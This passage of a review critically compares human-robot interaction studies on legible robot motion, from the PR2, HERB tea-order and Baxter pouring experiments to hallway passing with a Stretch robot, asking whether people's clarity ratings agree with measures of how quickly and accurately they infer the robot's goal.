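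The scoring was crude, though, because an answer counted as correct if it contained one of two keywords chosen for each task, such as "serve" or "deliver" for the drink. Someone who wrote that the robot wanted to give the customer a drink would have been marked wrong. The method could also accept wrong answers, such as that the robot was waiting for the person to open the door, because "open" was a keyword. The share of correct answers ranged from 84 per cent for the door to 29 per cent for showing a person into a room, where the keywords were "direct" and "greet", and some of that difference surely comes from the words people chose.

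Takayama and colleagues suggest that the scenes were also too easy to interpret. A clip with only a robot, a person and a door leaves little doubt about what the robot will do. Viewers could replay the clips, and nobody measured how quickly they understood them. Forethought could have helped people recognize the task sooner without changing the answer they eventually gave.

Forethought also made the robot seem more appealing (4.83 versus 4.27) and more approachable (5.05 versus 4.54). People who found the robot more appealing tended to be surer of their answers, with a correlation of .42. Generally liking the robot may have made people rate themselves as surer, but a correlation can't show which came first.

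In a second set of clips, PR2 succeeded or failed and sometimes reacted by looking pleased or disappointed. Viewers rated it as smarter when it reacted, even after a failure. They had already seen the outcome by then, so these ratings don't measure how well they inferred its goal.

Takayama and colleagues measured readability by keyword matches and by how sure observers were, and they report that animation-inspired motion improved only sureness. Cohen and colleagues cite the study as showing that such motion can make robot actions more readable. Someone who reads only that citation could easily take it as evidence that people understood the robot better.

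Anticipation can improve accuracy when researchers measure the right moment. In *Anticipation in Robot Motion*, Gielniak and Thomaz wrote a program that finds the pose that carries a gesture's meaning and makes the robot reach it sooner. To check the program's choices, they showed 224 people single frames from 13 gestures and asked them to name each gesture or decline to guess. For 12 of the 13, more people could name the gesture from the chosen pose than from any other frame. From the best frame of each gesture, 94 per cent of people could name a bow, but only 9 per cent could name a gesture meaning "Mmm... tasty".

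In a later experiment with moving gestures, people identified the gestures earlier and more accurately when the motion included anticipation. Choosing to name a gesture early is a sign of confidence, so confidence and accuracy appear to have improved together. But these gestures had familiar meanings that viewers could recognize, while a reach towards one of two cups gives them only a direction.

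### Larger gestures and livelier ratings

A year after the PR2 study, Gielniak and Thomaz (2012) tested a different animation technique in *Enhancing Interaction Through Exaggerated Motion Synthesis*. They use "exaggerated" more broadly than researchers who build legibility planners do. Their program amplifies a gesture's main movements and reduces its incidental ones, but it has no rival goal to steer the motion away from.

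A humanoid robot called Simon acted out an Aesop fable while a computer voice narrated it. Some people saw all 13 gestures amplified, some saw none amplified, and others saw a mixture. They then rated the motion on 16 qualities from 1 to 7. People who saw all the gestures amplified found the motion more engaging than those who saw none amplified (5.24 versus 3.53) and more entertaining (5.20 versus 3.67). They also found it more cartoon-like and less realistic. The 16 qualities did not include clarity or ease of understanding.

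The researchers' correctness scores measured memory. In the first experiment, 54 people filled in missing words from the narration. They remembered "high above" 78 per cent of the time if an amplified gesture had accompanied the line, compared with 37 per cent otherwise, and the other five words followed the same pattern. Each of the four groups had only about 14 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In the second experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked longer at the parts of the robot whose movements had been amplified.

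Amplified gestures can therefore hold people's attention and help them remember a story. This experiment couldn't test whether they also make a robot's goal easier to infer, because the narrator told everyone what was happening. Attention to the moving hand might help people infer the goal if the hand points at it, but might hurt if the hand makes a large detour past something else.

Designers who follow people's preferences could end up with rather large movements. In the second experiment, participants also adjusted the motion of a virtual Simon on a scale where 1 was the most that the robot's motors could safely produce. On average, they found the gestures most human-like at 0.43 but liked them best at 0.73. A designer who chose the level people liked best would go well past human-like motion and still not know whether people could read the gestures.

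*Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a review of 27 articles, concludes that animation techniques improve both how people perceive a robot and how well they understand its intentions. The PR2 and Simon experiments give good reason to treat these two benefits separately, because both found clear improvements in how people perceived the robot, but neither found that people named its goal more accurately.

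### A motion that looks clear and misleads

The most worrying result would be a motion that people rate as clearer than another but whose goal they identify less accurately. To show this, researchers would have to test at least two motions, ask people to name each motion's goal and rate its clarity, and collect the ratings before people find out whether they were right. No published study seems to show this cleanly.

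Cohen and colleagues found that people were surer without a signal than with body movement, but right much less often. This comes close to showing that motion can look clear and still be misread, but people rated their confidence in their own answers, not the clarity of the motion, and the videos that left them surer had no expressive motion to rate. With the PR2 robot, the motion that made people surer was at least no harder to read.

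Related evidence on emotion-like expressions is mixed. *An Approach to Elicit Human-Understandable Robot Expressions to Support Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) tested movements meant to show curiosity. People read one of them correctly at least 96 per cent of the time, but rated two others as more "information-seeking", which is surely part of being curious. So the expression people read best was not the one they rated highest on the intended quality. Ratings of understandability, however, did agree with accuracy. In one pair of expressions, 73 per cent of answers were right for one and 21 per cent for the other, and people also rated the first as more understandable, which is unsurprising given such a large gap.

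Researchers have found motions that lead people to infer the wrong goal. Kebüde and colleagues' exaggerated reach made guesses worse, and most people misread the goal of Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot arm when they saw it from the wrong side. Neither study reports how clear those motions looked.

Nikolaidis and colleagues did collect confidence ratings for their moving dot, but their combined score counts every wrong answer as zero. Someone who chose the wrong goal with a confidence rating of 7 therefore scored the same as someone who chose it with a rating of 1, although only the first would be likely to act on the mistake. Reporting confidence separately for right and wrong answers would show this difference without requiring more data.

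NICO's conflicting trials would be useful for studying clear but misleading motion, because the robot's gaze can be easy to see and still point to the wrong place. If participants rated the clarity of the movement and their own confidence after each touch, researchers could find out whether participants notice the conflict or follow the robot's gaze without doubt.

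## Do ratings and performance agree when people work with a robot arm?

Someone who misreads a robot during a shared task, unlike someone watching a video, may start late or reach for the wrong thing, so researchers can compare how people rated the motion with how well they worked alongside it. Ratings and performance are both worse when the motion is really confusing, but they agree less reliably about the smaller difference between a direct reach and an exaggerated one. Exaggeration made people faster but hardly changed their ratings when they filled tea orders with a robot, while it raised their ratings but hardly made them faster when they poured cups with one.

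### Filling tea orders

Dragan and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with HERB, the two-armed robot from the 2013 experiment. The robot fetched a coloured cup, the person collected ingredients from bins of the same colour, and both put their items on a tray.

Each round had four orders. People knew that the robot would take the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so they had to infer its goal only for the first and third orders. For the second and fourth, only one cup was left in the row. The front cups stood far apart, so even a direct reach made the first goal clear. The back cups stood close together, and the researchers used the third order as the real test.

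After a practice round with direct reaches, everyone did one round with each of three kinds of motion, which the researchers introduced only as different "programs". These were predictable motion, legible motion with the usual exaggeration, and *functional motion*, which reaches the goal and avoids collisions but ignores the observer. The planner for functional motion tries random arm positions until it finds a chain of them that leads to the cup, then shortens the path. All the movements took the same amount of time.

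Functional motion came from a random planner, which produces a different path each time. The researchers generated a small set of functional paths for each situation and kept the one with the lowest model legibility score, to include cases where functional motion happens to mislead. The study therefore compares the other motions with an unlucky functional path rather than a typical one. This choice didn't change the legible or predictable paths, but it may have affected how people rated them.

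### Faster inferences, similar ratings

Coordination time was how long people took to name the right cup or reach for its ingredients. On the ambiguous third order, it was a third shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 people were faster with legible motion. It was much longer with functional motion than with either. On the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

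The clock stopped only when someone inferred the goal correctly, so a wrong guess made the time longer. The published times don't show how often people guessed wrong.

The researchers also timed the whole order, until the last ingredient touched the tray, and found no significant difference between legible and predictable motion (p = .27). One possible reason is that some people in the videos picked the right colour early but were still unsure and looked back at the arm to check, which used up part of their head start.

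The statistical analysis may also have hidden a real difference. The paper describes it as a repeated-measures analysis, which compares each person with themselves, but the reported degrees of freedom (2 and 51) fit an analysis that treats the 54 times as coming from 54 different people. That analysis counts the variation between quick and slow people as noise. Of the 18 people, 15 finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. If the motion made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. Legible motion probably saved some time on the whole order.

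A third measure, concurrent motion (the time when both the person and the robot were moving), was uninformative. The researchers expected people to wait for the arm to stop when it moved functionally, but people worked while it was still moving. The robot always took longer than they did, so concurrent motion equaled the time people spent gathering ingredients.

The table compares these results with the ratings.

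| Measure | Predictable compared with functional | Legible compared with predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination time | Shorter (p < .0001) | A third shorter (p = .01) |
| Total task time | Shorter (p < .0001) | No significant difference (p = .27) |
| Rated legibility | Higher (p < .0001) | No significant difference |
| Rated predictability | Higher (p < .0001) | No significant difference |
| Choice of best program | Higher, but p = .08 | Higher (p < .01) |

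The rating scales distinguished functional motion from the other two as clearly as the times did. But the legibility scale alone showed no significant benefit from exaggeration, even though almost everyone inferred the goal sooner when the motion was exaggerated.

One reason is that the ratings had little room to rise. When people rated how easy it was to predict which cup the robot was reaching for, predictable motion averaged 6 out of 7 and legible motion averaged 6.61. The study also included a very confusing motion, which may have pushed both ratings up, because a direct reach seems clear next to an arm that twists and turns. The scale's items about the robot's mind also reduced the overall difference. For example, ratings of whether the robot could reason about how to help were almost the same for both motions (5.11 and 5.27).

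The choice of best program gave the opposite pattern. This measure combined three questions: which program people were fastest with, which was easiest and which they preferred. Legible motion won clearly, and 12 of the 18 people preferred it. Predictable motion did not score significantly better than functional motion here, despite being much better on every other measure. This may be because people could choose only one of the three programs, so being second best counted for little.

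Ratings of legible and predictable motion differed most on how fluently the team worked together, but even that difference was not significant. People felt equally safe with both.

Dragan (2015) summarizes the findings more generously in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, writing that users trust a legible robot more and think it is more capable. The published results support this when legible motion is compared with functional motion, but the differences between legible and predictable motion were not significant. This evidence therefore gives robot designers no reason to expect that users will trust a robot more if it makes an exaggerated reach instead of a direct one.

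More extroverted people were less likely to prefer legible motion (r = −.49, p = .04), but extroversion did not correlate with whether legible motion made them faster. The researchers measured several personality traits in only 18 people, so the link with preference could easily be a coincidence, and they say it needs more research.

### Why the exaggerated reach seemed expected

People tended to rate the legible motion as both more legible and more predictable than the predictable motion. Dragan and colleagues had predicted the first result, but they had expected people to rate the predictable motion as more predictable. Across all the rounds, the two ratings had a correlation of .91.

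The researchers conclude that people rationalized the motion, coming to see whichever reach was easy to work with as the one they would have expected. Some people described the exaggerated reach as "direct" or "efficient". Others called the direct reach inefficient, or wrongly thought it had first gone towards the other cup.

If that's right, people's answers about predictability after a shared task may reflect how well the task went more than what they expected beforehand.

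The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes the functional motion, which people rated low on both scales. Suppose people rated functional motion about 3 on each scale and the other two motions about 6, with a standard deviation of 0.7 around those averages. Even if the two scales were unrelated within each kind of motion, the correlation over all 54 pairs of ratings would be about .80. Choosing functional paths that were especially hard to read probably made the correlation larger.

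People's comments and their tendency to rate exaggerated reaches as more expected are better evidence of rationalization. The practice round strengthens this evidence because the robot reached directly in it, partly to make people expect direct reaches, yet people still didn't rate them as more expected.

The researchers tested their explanation in the online follow-up described earlier, in which people did not have to infer a goal and act on it. The preference for the exaggerated reach disappeared, and people chose the direct reach as closer to their expectations about 70 per cent of the time.

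The result fits the explanation, but the follow-up changed several things at once. People watched videos, chose between two motions instead of rating them, and never saw the functional motion. The p-value is also doubtful, as explained earlier. In the 2013 experiment, people who only watched HERB rated its exaggerated path at least as close as the direct path to what they had imagined. They had no shared task to rationalize, so some of the tea study's result may come from what people expect of HERB's arm.

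People rationalized the functional motion differently, by giving the robot motives. They said that the robot was searching, had its own agenda or "tricked me". One person preferred this motion to the other two programs, and a couple rated it the most intelligent. Three people called it "exaggerated", and one of them complained that this hid which cup the robot was reaching for. People can therefore use the word for a motion that hides the goal, even though exaggeration in the planner's sense makes the goal clearer, so researchers should be careful about using it in a questionnaire.

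### Pouring into the same bin

*Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2018) used the tea study's legibility scale and found the reverse pattern. In the study, 18 university students each worked with a robot to empty cups into bins. The student picked a cup on the left or right, and the robot took one from the other side. The robot then moved its cup to one of two bins, and the student had to pour into the same one.

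The robot used either predictable or legible motion on its way to the bin. The researchers also varied how early it recognized the student's choice of cup. With intent recognition, it tracked the student's hand and could identify the cup before the student grasped it. Without intent recognition, it detected the choice only once the cup was missing from the table. Every student worked with all four combinations.

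Legible motion raised ratings of legibility (p < .01), the robot's capability (p < .01), team fluency (p < .05) and the robot's contribution (p < .05). But it had only a marginal effect on when students started moving towards a bin (p of about .09), and it did not significantly affect the time from that first movement until they poured.

The robot's motion may have been clearer than the students' starting times suggest, though it may also have looked clearer without being much clearer. Many students tried to pour at the same moment as the robot rather than finish quickly, so someone who recognized the bin at once and waited could start at the same time as someone who recognized it late. The tea study had less of this problem because the researchers asked people to say the colour aloud.

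Chang and colleagues therefore looked at how much of the time the student and the robot were both moving. The effect of motion type depended on whether the robot used intent recognition (p < .01). Without intent recognition, students moved at the same time as the robot more with legible motion than with predictable motion. With intent recognition, they did so more with predictable motion. The researchers suggest that students matched the robot's pace, which was consistent in both of these combinations. The robot was slow with legible motion and no intent recognition, because it waited and took a longer path. It was quick with predictable motion and intent recognition, because it acted early and moved directly. Moving at the same time is part of teamwork, but it measures goal inference only indirectly.

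Ratings differed between motions here but not in the tea study, for two likely reasons. First, this study had no functional motion, so students compared a fairly clear motion with a clearer one and may have used more of the scale. Second, the reported degrees of freedom (1 and 17) show that the analysis compared each student with themselves, which makes small, consistent differences easier to detect. The two studies' findings on ratings may therefore be closer than their p-values suggest.

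The paper's discussion reports that legible motion improved most of the subjective measures, but cites this as support for a hypothesis about objective measures. This may just be a numbering mistake, since the next hypothesis was about perceptions.

At the end, 14 of the 18 students said that one program had performed significantly better than the rest. Of those, 11 chose a program with legible motion, and 7 of the 11 chose the one that also had intent recognition. Intent recognition changed how people coordinated but did not significantly improve the performance measures, so the students were evidently judging performance by more than speed.

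### Three people waiting for water

When several people share one robot arm, inferring its goal can also help those it isn't serving. In *"Me and You Together" Movement Impact in Multi-user Collaboration Tasks* (2017), Faria, Silva and colleagues had Baxter pour water for 33 people in groups of three. The robot served the cups in random order. Each person had to work out whether the robot was coming to them, then either help it reach their cup or move the cup out of the way.

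The researchers compared predictable motion, legible motion and a hybrid that chose between the two. With the hybrid, the arm reached directly for the target if other cups closely surrounded it or if only one cup was left to serve. If all the other cups were on one side of the target, the arm approached in a wide curve from the free side.

| Motion | Median time to understand "it's for me" | Median time to understand "it's not for me" | Movements that led to a wrong serving | Votes for least confusing |
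|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 2.63 s | 2.66 s | 6 of 33 | 9 |
| Legible | 3.00 s | 1.59 s | 1 of 33 | 13 |
| Hybrid | 1.70 s | 1.11 s | 0 of 33 | 11 |

The hybrid motion was significantly faster than the predictable and legible motions on both time measures. People also rated it more legible than the predictable motion (p = .001) and the legible motion (p = .013). Here, the motion with the highest legibility rating also had the fastest times.

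They also agreed in showing no clear difference between always moving predictably and always moving legibly. Legible motion may still have helped people see that the robot wasn't coming to them when it wasn't their turn. For this case, the paper reports a p-value of .77, but its test statistic of −1.778 would normally correspond to about .075, which is still not significant.

The votes for the least confusing motion don't match the errors. Predictable motion caused six of the seven wrong servings, but nine people still called it the least confusing. People voted from their own experience, which could easily include none of these errors. Each error directly involved only two people, the one who should have got the water and the one who did, so at least 21 of the 33 people were not directly involved in an error with predictable motion. The error counts are also small, and the researchers found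 no statistically significant difference between them.

The times are also flawed, because the person served last in each group already knew it was their turn. About a third of the "it's for me" times therefore involved no inference from the motion.

### Steering an arm with a joystick

Liu and colleagues asked 15 people to steer a real robot arm towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart. The robot inferred which box they wanted and helped them reach it. Each person did five trials with ordinary assistance and five with legible assistance, in random order. After each trial, they rated how intuitive the robot's behaviour was and how well they had collaborated with it.

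| Measure | Ordinary assistance | Legible assistance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated intuitiveness (1 to 10) | 5.08 | 8.25 | +62% |
| Rated collaboration (1 to 10) | 5.28 | 8.17 | +55% |
| Control effort | 19.96 | 14.50 | −27% |
| Task time | 9.91 s | 11.13 s | +12% |

All four differences were significant. The test statistic for task time also implies that each of the 15 people took longer on average with legible assistance. The ratings favoured legible motion even though the task took longer, which makes sense if people care more about knowing what the robot is doing than about saving a second.

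Control effort is how hard people pushed the joystick, averaged over the trial. It was 27 per cent lower in the legible trials, but those trials lasted longer, so total pushing fell by less. Multiplying average effort by average time gives a drop of about 18 per cent.

Liu and colleagues take the lower effort as evidence that people recognized the robot's inference and let it take over. This is plausible, but control effort doesn't measure goal inference. The assistance system gives the robot more control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the box, and full control if the person lets go. Someone might push less because they know the robot has inferred which box they want, because the arm is already going roughly the right way, or because pushing doesn't seem to have much effect. Someone who wrongly believes the robot has inferred the right box would also push less.

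Their simulation gives better reason to trust control effort as a behavioural proxy for inference, because people also had to name the target the robot had inferred. Effort fell significantly from no legibility term to the medium weight, then hardly changed from medium to high. Accuracy likewise improved and then levelled off, while rated intuitiveness kept rising. So effort tracked accuracy better than the intuitiveness ratings did. However, the arm study used a different weight, and nobody tested how well people could identify the robot's guess from the resulting motion.

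The paper also reports a correlation of .926 between intuitiveness and collaboration in the arm study, and concludes that perceived understanding is the main driver of the collaborative experience. But both measures are ratings that the same people gave moments apart, after they had seen how the trial ended. Someone who was pleased with a trial may well have rated it high on both. The correlation also combines ordinary and legible assistance, so the gap between them raises it, just as functional motion raised the correlation in the tea study. Correlating each person's ratings with their accuracy would show much better whether ratings reflect understanding, but the arm study has no accuracy data.

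In the simulation, the two ratings had a lower correlation of .66. Some people found the high weight very intuitive but too assertive, and preferred working with the medium one. So the strong correlation in the arm study might weaken if the arm exaggerated its motion more.

Liu and colleagues also point out that they did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion might reveal the mistake sooner, or people might find it hard to resist following the robot's firm movement towards the wrong box. We can't tell which would happen from ratings of trials in which the robot usually helped.

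### Correcting a robot's mistakes

People who supervise a robot have to recognize its goal early enough to stop a mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 placements of coloured shapes in holes. They could take hold of the arm and guide it if they thought it was about to fail.

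The robot moved predictably, legibly or illegibly. When it moved illegibly, it first headed for holes it didn't intend to use. It was also either competent, planning to succeed in 75 per cent of trials, or incompetent, planning to succeed in 25 per cent. Each of the six combinations had ten people. To keep them motivated, the researchers told them that the robot was learning from them and that successful placements would earn them extra money. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan and everyone got the maximum payment.

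The researchers counted how often people missed necessary corrections and made unnecessary ones. Legibility had no significant effect on either. The researchers also found no evidence that people corrected a legible robot earlier.

With so few people, this is weak evidence that legibility doesn't matter. People supervising the incompetent robot missed an average of 11 per cent of necessary corrections, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If two groups of ten vary that much, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 10 points, so legible motion could have prevented most of the missed corrections without the study reliably detecting it.

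The illegible motion was designed to mislead, but it did not significantly reduce accuracy either. If the experiment couldn't detect harm from misleading motion, its failure to detect a benefit from clear motion is only weak evidence that there is no benefit.

The task probably also made legibility less important. People could wait as long as they liked before stepping in. When they corrected the incompetent robot, it had typically covered about 95 per cent of its path if it was moving predictably or legibly. By then, almost any motion shows where the arm is going. In half of the planned failures, the robot aimed for a spot near the right hole rather than for the wrong hole. An exaggerated path can show which hole the robot is heading for, but it presumably doesn't help people much in spotting a near miss.

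Whether people correct a robot also depends on more than what they infer about its goal. People missed 11 per cent of necessary corrections with the incompetent robot but only 3 per cent with the competent one. They made unnecessary corrections in 2 per cent of the incompetent robot's planned successes and 10 per cent of the competent robot's. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt. If so, someone who didn't step in may have known where the arm was going but hoped it would still succeed.

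Wang and colleagues cite the tea study as evidence that legible motion can improve trust. In their own experiment, everyone filled in questionnaires after the last trial on trust, workload, usability and how much agency the robot seemed to have. The paper doesn't report the results, so it is unknown whether people trusted the legible robot more, or found it less tiring to supervise, even though they were no better at judging when to correct it.

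## Do they agree when people walk past a mobile robot?

Someone who meets a robot head-on in a hallway needs to know which side it will pass on, but rarely where it will end up. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compared planners that convey the passing side with planners that convey the destination. Ratings of how clear the robot's intent was did not differ significantly between planners, but people and the robot got out of each other's way much earlier with some planners than with others. The rating item was about the robot's destination, which was obvious, and the timing measure can improve even if the person understands nothing, so these results don't show that the ratings missed an improvement in people's understanding.

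### Five planners in a hallway

The researchers used room dividers to build a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. In their first study, 45 people played factory inspectors, walking from one end to the other to put coloured stickers on an easel. Each time they set off, a wheeled robot called Stretch started from the opposite end. Everyone did five trials of six stickers each, with a different planner in each trial, and filled in a questionnaire after each one.

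All five planners made the robot head for its end of the hallway and avoid collisions. They differed in what else the motion conveyed:

- *Destination*: the robot makes clear which end of the hallway it is heading for.
- *Fixed side*: the robot steers towards the left or right, on a side chosen at random and kept for the whole encounter.
- *Adaptive side*: the robot steers towards whichever side the person seems less likely to take, judging by how they are walking.
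- *Social Momentum*: the robot reinforces whichever passing side is already emerging, which the planner works out from how the person and the robot are moving around each other.
- *Non-legible*: the robot has no legibility term and only makes progress and avoids collisions.

The destination planner applies the 2013 observer model to a hallway, with the two ends as the possible goals. A robot that drives straight towards one end is clearly not going to the other, so the direct path is also the most legible. But the oncoming person is likely to be using the same path. One participant complained that the robot "took the same path I was moving".

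### The clarity rating that did not change

People rated clarity by scoring the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go" from 1 to 7. The scores did not differ significantly between any of the five planners, although the researchers had expected the passing-side planners to score higher than the destination planner.

Taken literally, the statement was equally true of all of them, because the robot always went to the far end of the hallway, in the opposite direction to the person. Everybody must have known this after one or two passes. A participant could therefore give the top rating to a robot that had just blocked their way.

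Some participants may have taken "where the robot wants to go" to mean the side it would pass on, and others to mean its destination. Mixing the two would make any difference between planners harder to detect. The paper gives no averages for this item, so it is unclear whether most ratings were near the top of the scale, as expected if people were thinking of the destination.

The study was sensitive enough to detect differences in other ratings. People scored the robot's competence from 1 to 9, and differences of about 0.6 points were significant. Their ratings of the statement "The robot will bump into me in the future" also differed. They thought a collision was more likely with the destination and fixed-side planners than with Social Momentum or the adaptive-side planner, and more likely with the non-legible planner than with Social Momentum.

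That statement is about the next encounter rather than the end of the hallway, and it isn't a clarity rating, because someone can be quite sure that a robot is about to hit them. But responses to it suggest that participants noticed differences in how the robot passed them and could report those differences when asked.

The study also had two planned measures of how people walked. Path irregularity, or how much people turned unnecessarily, did not differ significantly between planners, but average acceleration did. People changed speed more abruptly near a robot using the destination or non-legible planner than near one using any of the three passing-side planners. However, smooth walking is only a behavioural proxy for inference.

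### Measuring when the conflict was resolved

After finding no difference on the clarity item, Goyal and colleagues went back to the recorded movements and calculated a *conflict-resolution time*. It is based on a prediction of how closely the person and the robot would pass if both kept their current speed and direction. Let $\Delta p$ be the robot's position relative to the person and $\Delta v$ its relative velocity. The time until they are closest, $\tau$, and their distance at that moment are

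$$\tau = \max\left(0,\; -\frac{\Delta p \cdot \Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|^2}\right), \qquad \text{predicted clearance} = \|\Delta p + \tau\,\Delta v\|$$

Two agents moving straight at each other have a predicted clearance of zero, which rises as soon as one of them veers off. The researchers found the moment after which the predicted clearance stayed at 0.8 metres or more, measured from centre to centre, and counted the seconds from then until the person and the robot passed each other. A longer time means they settled the encounter earlier.

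The researchers also calculated the robot's share of the avoidance. At each step, they compared the actual drop in conflict with the drop there would have been if the robot had kept its previous velocity. The table shows both measures next to two of the ratings.

| Planner | Competence (1 to 9) | Discomfort (1 to 9) | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
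| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 0.23 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 0.19 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 0.18 |
| Non-legible | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 0.09 |

With the three passing-side planners, people and the robot settled the encounter more than a second before they met, compared with almost the last moment for the other two planners. The paper interprets a longer time between settling and meeting as a sign that the person recognized the robot's passing side earlier.

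The researchers chose this measure only after the planned one had shown no difference, which raises the risk of finding one by chance. They acknowledge this and call the analysis exploratory. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though, because the differences are large, the ranking was stable for thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0 metres, and the same order appeared among different people in the second study. It is less clear whether the measure has much to do with inference.

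### Clearance without inference

Suppose someone walks down a hallway at 1.1 metres per second, looking at their phone, 30 cm to one side of the centre. A robot comes towards them along the centre at 0.33 metres per second, then moves 50 cm sideways, away from the person, so that their parallel paths are 80 cm apart. If the robot finishes moving over while they are still 2.3 metres apart, they will pass each other about 1.6 seconds later. The conflict-resolution time is therefore at least 1.6 seconds, about the average for Social Momentum, even though the person never looked up.

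Conversely, someone may see immediately which side the robot is taking but keep walking down the middle until the last moment, because they know they can easily step aside. Their conflict-resolution time will be close to zero.

The measure also depends on how closely people are willing to pass. If a person and the robot agree on sides early but pass 0.75 metres apart, the predicted clearance never settles above 0.8 metres. The paper doesn't say how it counts such encounters. They may have been common in a hallway only 2 metres wide, although the stable ranking at 0.6 metres suggests they don't explain the whole difference.

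Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, developed the measure of each agent's share of responsibility and tested it in simulation. In one test, a robot and a simulated pedestrian called Alice are on a head-on course. Alice keeps a fixed speed and heading without responding to anything. The robot resolves the conflict by steering round Alice, and the measure assigns the robot 100 per cent of the responsibility. Alice can't infer anything, so a resolved conflict isn't by itself evidence of inference.

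The people in the hallway were not like Alice. Even with Social Momentum, the robot did only 23 per cent of the avoidance. If people did the rest, their share was 77 per cent, compared with 91 per cent with the destination planner. They were clearly reacting to something. But Social Momentum also made the robot move aside earliest and farthest, which directly lengthens the conflict-resolution time, whatever the person does.

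The side on which people passed is better evidence that they responded to the robot. They favoured one side, presumably out of habit, and passed on it in 69 per cent of all encounters. The share was 81 per cent with the destination planner and 76 per cent with the non-legible planner, neither of which signals a side, but only about half with the fixed-side planner, which chose its side at random. We would expect about half if people nearly always gave up their habitual side when the robot took it.

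However, it doesn't show that people predicted what the robot would do. Once a robot has moved to one side of a narrow hallway, the other side is the only way through. A person can take it because they see free space, without thinking about the robot's intent. To measure inference, researchers would have to ask people which side the robot would take before it moved there. Goyal and colleagues leave direct measurement of people's inferences to future work.

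### When competence ratings followed behaviour

Competence ratings agreed with the timing measure at the extremes. Social Momentum had the earliest resolution and the highest rating, and the destination planner had the latest resolution and the lowest rating. People also walked less smoothly with the destination planner than with the passing-side planners, and they found it more mentally and physically demanding than the adaptive-side planner and Social Momentum.

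In between, the two measures didn't match. The fixed-side planner resolved conflicts almost a second earlier than the non-legible one, and people walked more smoothly beside the robot, but they rated both planners 5.05 for competence. The adaptive-side planner resolved conflicts no earlier than the fixed-side one, but people rated it significantly more competent and less uncomfortable.

Only one of those two planners takes account of the person. Participants said that the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style", while one praised the adaptive robot for "giving me space". People apparently rated the robot as competent when it accommodated them, and committing early to a side was not enough.

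Competence ratings are therefore a poor measure of clarity, because a robot that gives way is more pleasant to meet even if nobody can tell beforehand that it will. The researchers acknowledge that with the two adaptive planners, the same movement is both a clear signal and considerate behaviour, so the study can't separate their effects. The fixed-side planner partly separates them. Its signal was clear but sometimes inconvenient, and people rated it no better than the non-legible planner.

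### Walking while listening

In the second study, another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering comprehension questions on a phone. The robot used Social Momentum, the adaptive-side planner, or the non-legible planner. The researchers compared these people with the undistracted participants from the first study.

The timing measure differed significantly between planners, but none of the ratings did. People also accelerated less when the robot used Social Momentum than when it used the non-legible planner (p < .05). Acceleration was also lower with the adaptive-side planner, but not significantly. The researchers conclude that legible motion can help people coordinate with a robot even when their ratings don't show the benefit. They suggest that distracted people may respond to the robot's motion at the edge of their attention, without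 thinking about its intent.

The conflict-resolution times themselves give a reason for caution.

| Planner | Undistracted people | Distracted people |
|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 2.35 s |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 1.78 s |
| Non-legible | 0.28 s | 0.81 s |

With every planner, the time was longer for distracted people. A longer time therefore probably doesn't mean an earlier inference, because that would imply that people doing a listening test understood the robot sooner than people with nothing else to do.

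Slower walking explains a little of the increase. Distracted people walked at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11, so they and the robot took about 12 per cent longer to cover the same distance. But the time rose by 44 per cent with Social Momentum and nearly tripled with the non-legible planner. The robot also did more of the avoiding (its share rose from 0.14 to 0.20 for the non-legible planner), and it accelerated more abruptly. The two groups were different people, and the paper doesn't test the difference between their times. Still, the results fit the explanation that the robot made up for people's inattention better than the explanation that people inferred its intent earlier.

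The missing rating differences are also weaker evidence than they seem. Undistracted people rated the two adaptive planners as more competent than the non-legible one, while distracted people's ratings did not differ significantly. A result can be significant in one group and not in another by chance, so this contrast doesn't show that distraction removed the effect. When the researchers tested whether distraction changed the differences between planners, they found no evidence that it did, for ratings or any other measure.

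They also observe that distracted people's ratings varied less, which they suggest made differences between planners harder to detect. But the variation they report is what remains after accounting for the planner, trial order and each person's general tendency. Less of this variation would normally make a real difference easier to detect, so it can't explain why none appeared.

Distraction can't explain the result for the clarity item, which showed no significant difference in either study. The item's wording is a simpler explanation, because the robot's destination was just as obvious to people with earbuds as to those without.

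The distraction may not have been very demanding either, since about 91 per cent of the participants answered every comprehension question correctly. The robot also never moved faster than 0.33 metres per second, which left plenty of time to glance at it. The researchers say this low speed probably let people concentrate on the listening task without fearing a collision.

Taylor (2024), in *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, tested distraction with a more direct measure of inference. Thirty-two people, with and without a second task to do, watched a wheeled robot called Fetch move among six possible goals. In some layouts, the robot first had to cross an area where its goal was bound to be ambiguous. In those layouts, whether or not people were distracted, they were confident of the goal for longer if the robot saved its legible movements for later in the path than if it tried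 to be legible from the start.

The result also bears on the idea that signaling earlier is always better, which is built into both the $T-t$ weighting of the 2013 score and the conflict-resolution time. A robot can't usefully signal one of six goals while several of them still lie in the same direction. Passing someone in a hallway is simpler, because there are only two sides and the robot can move to either at any time.

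### Moving aside too early

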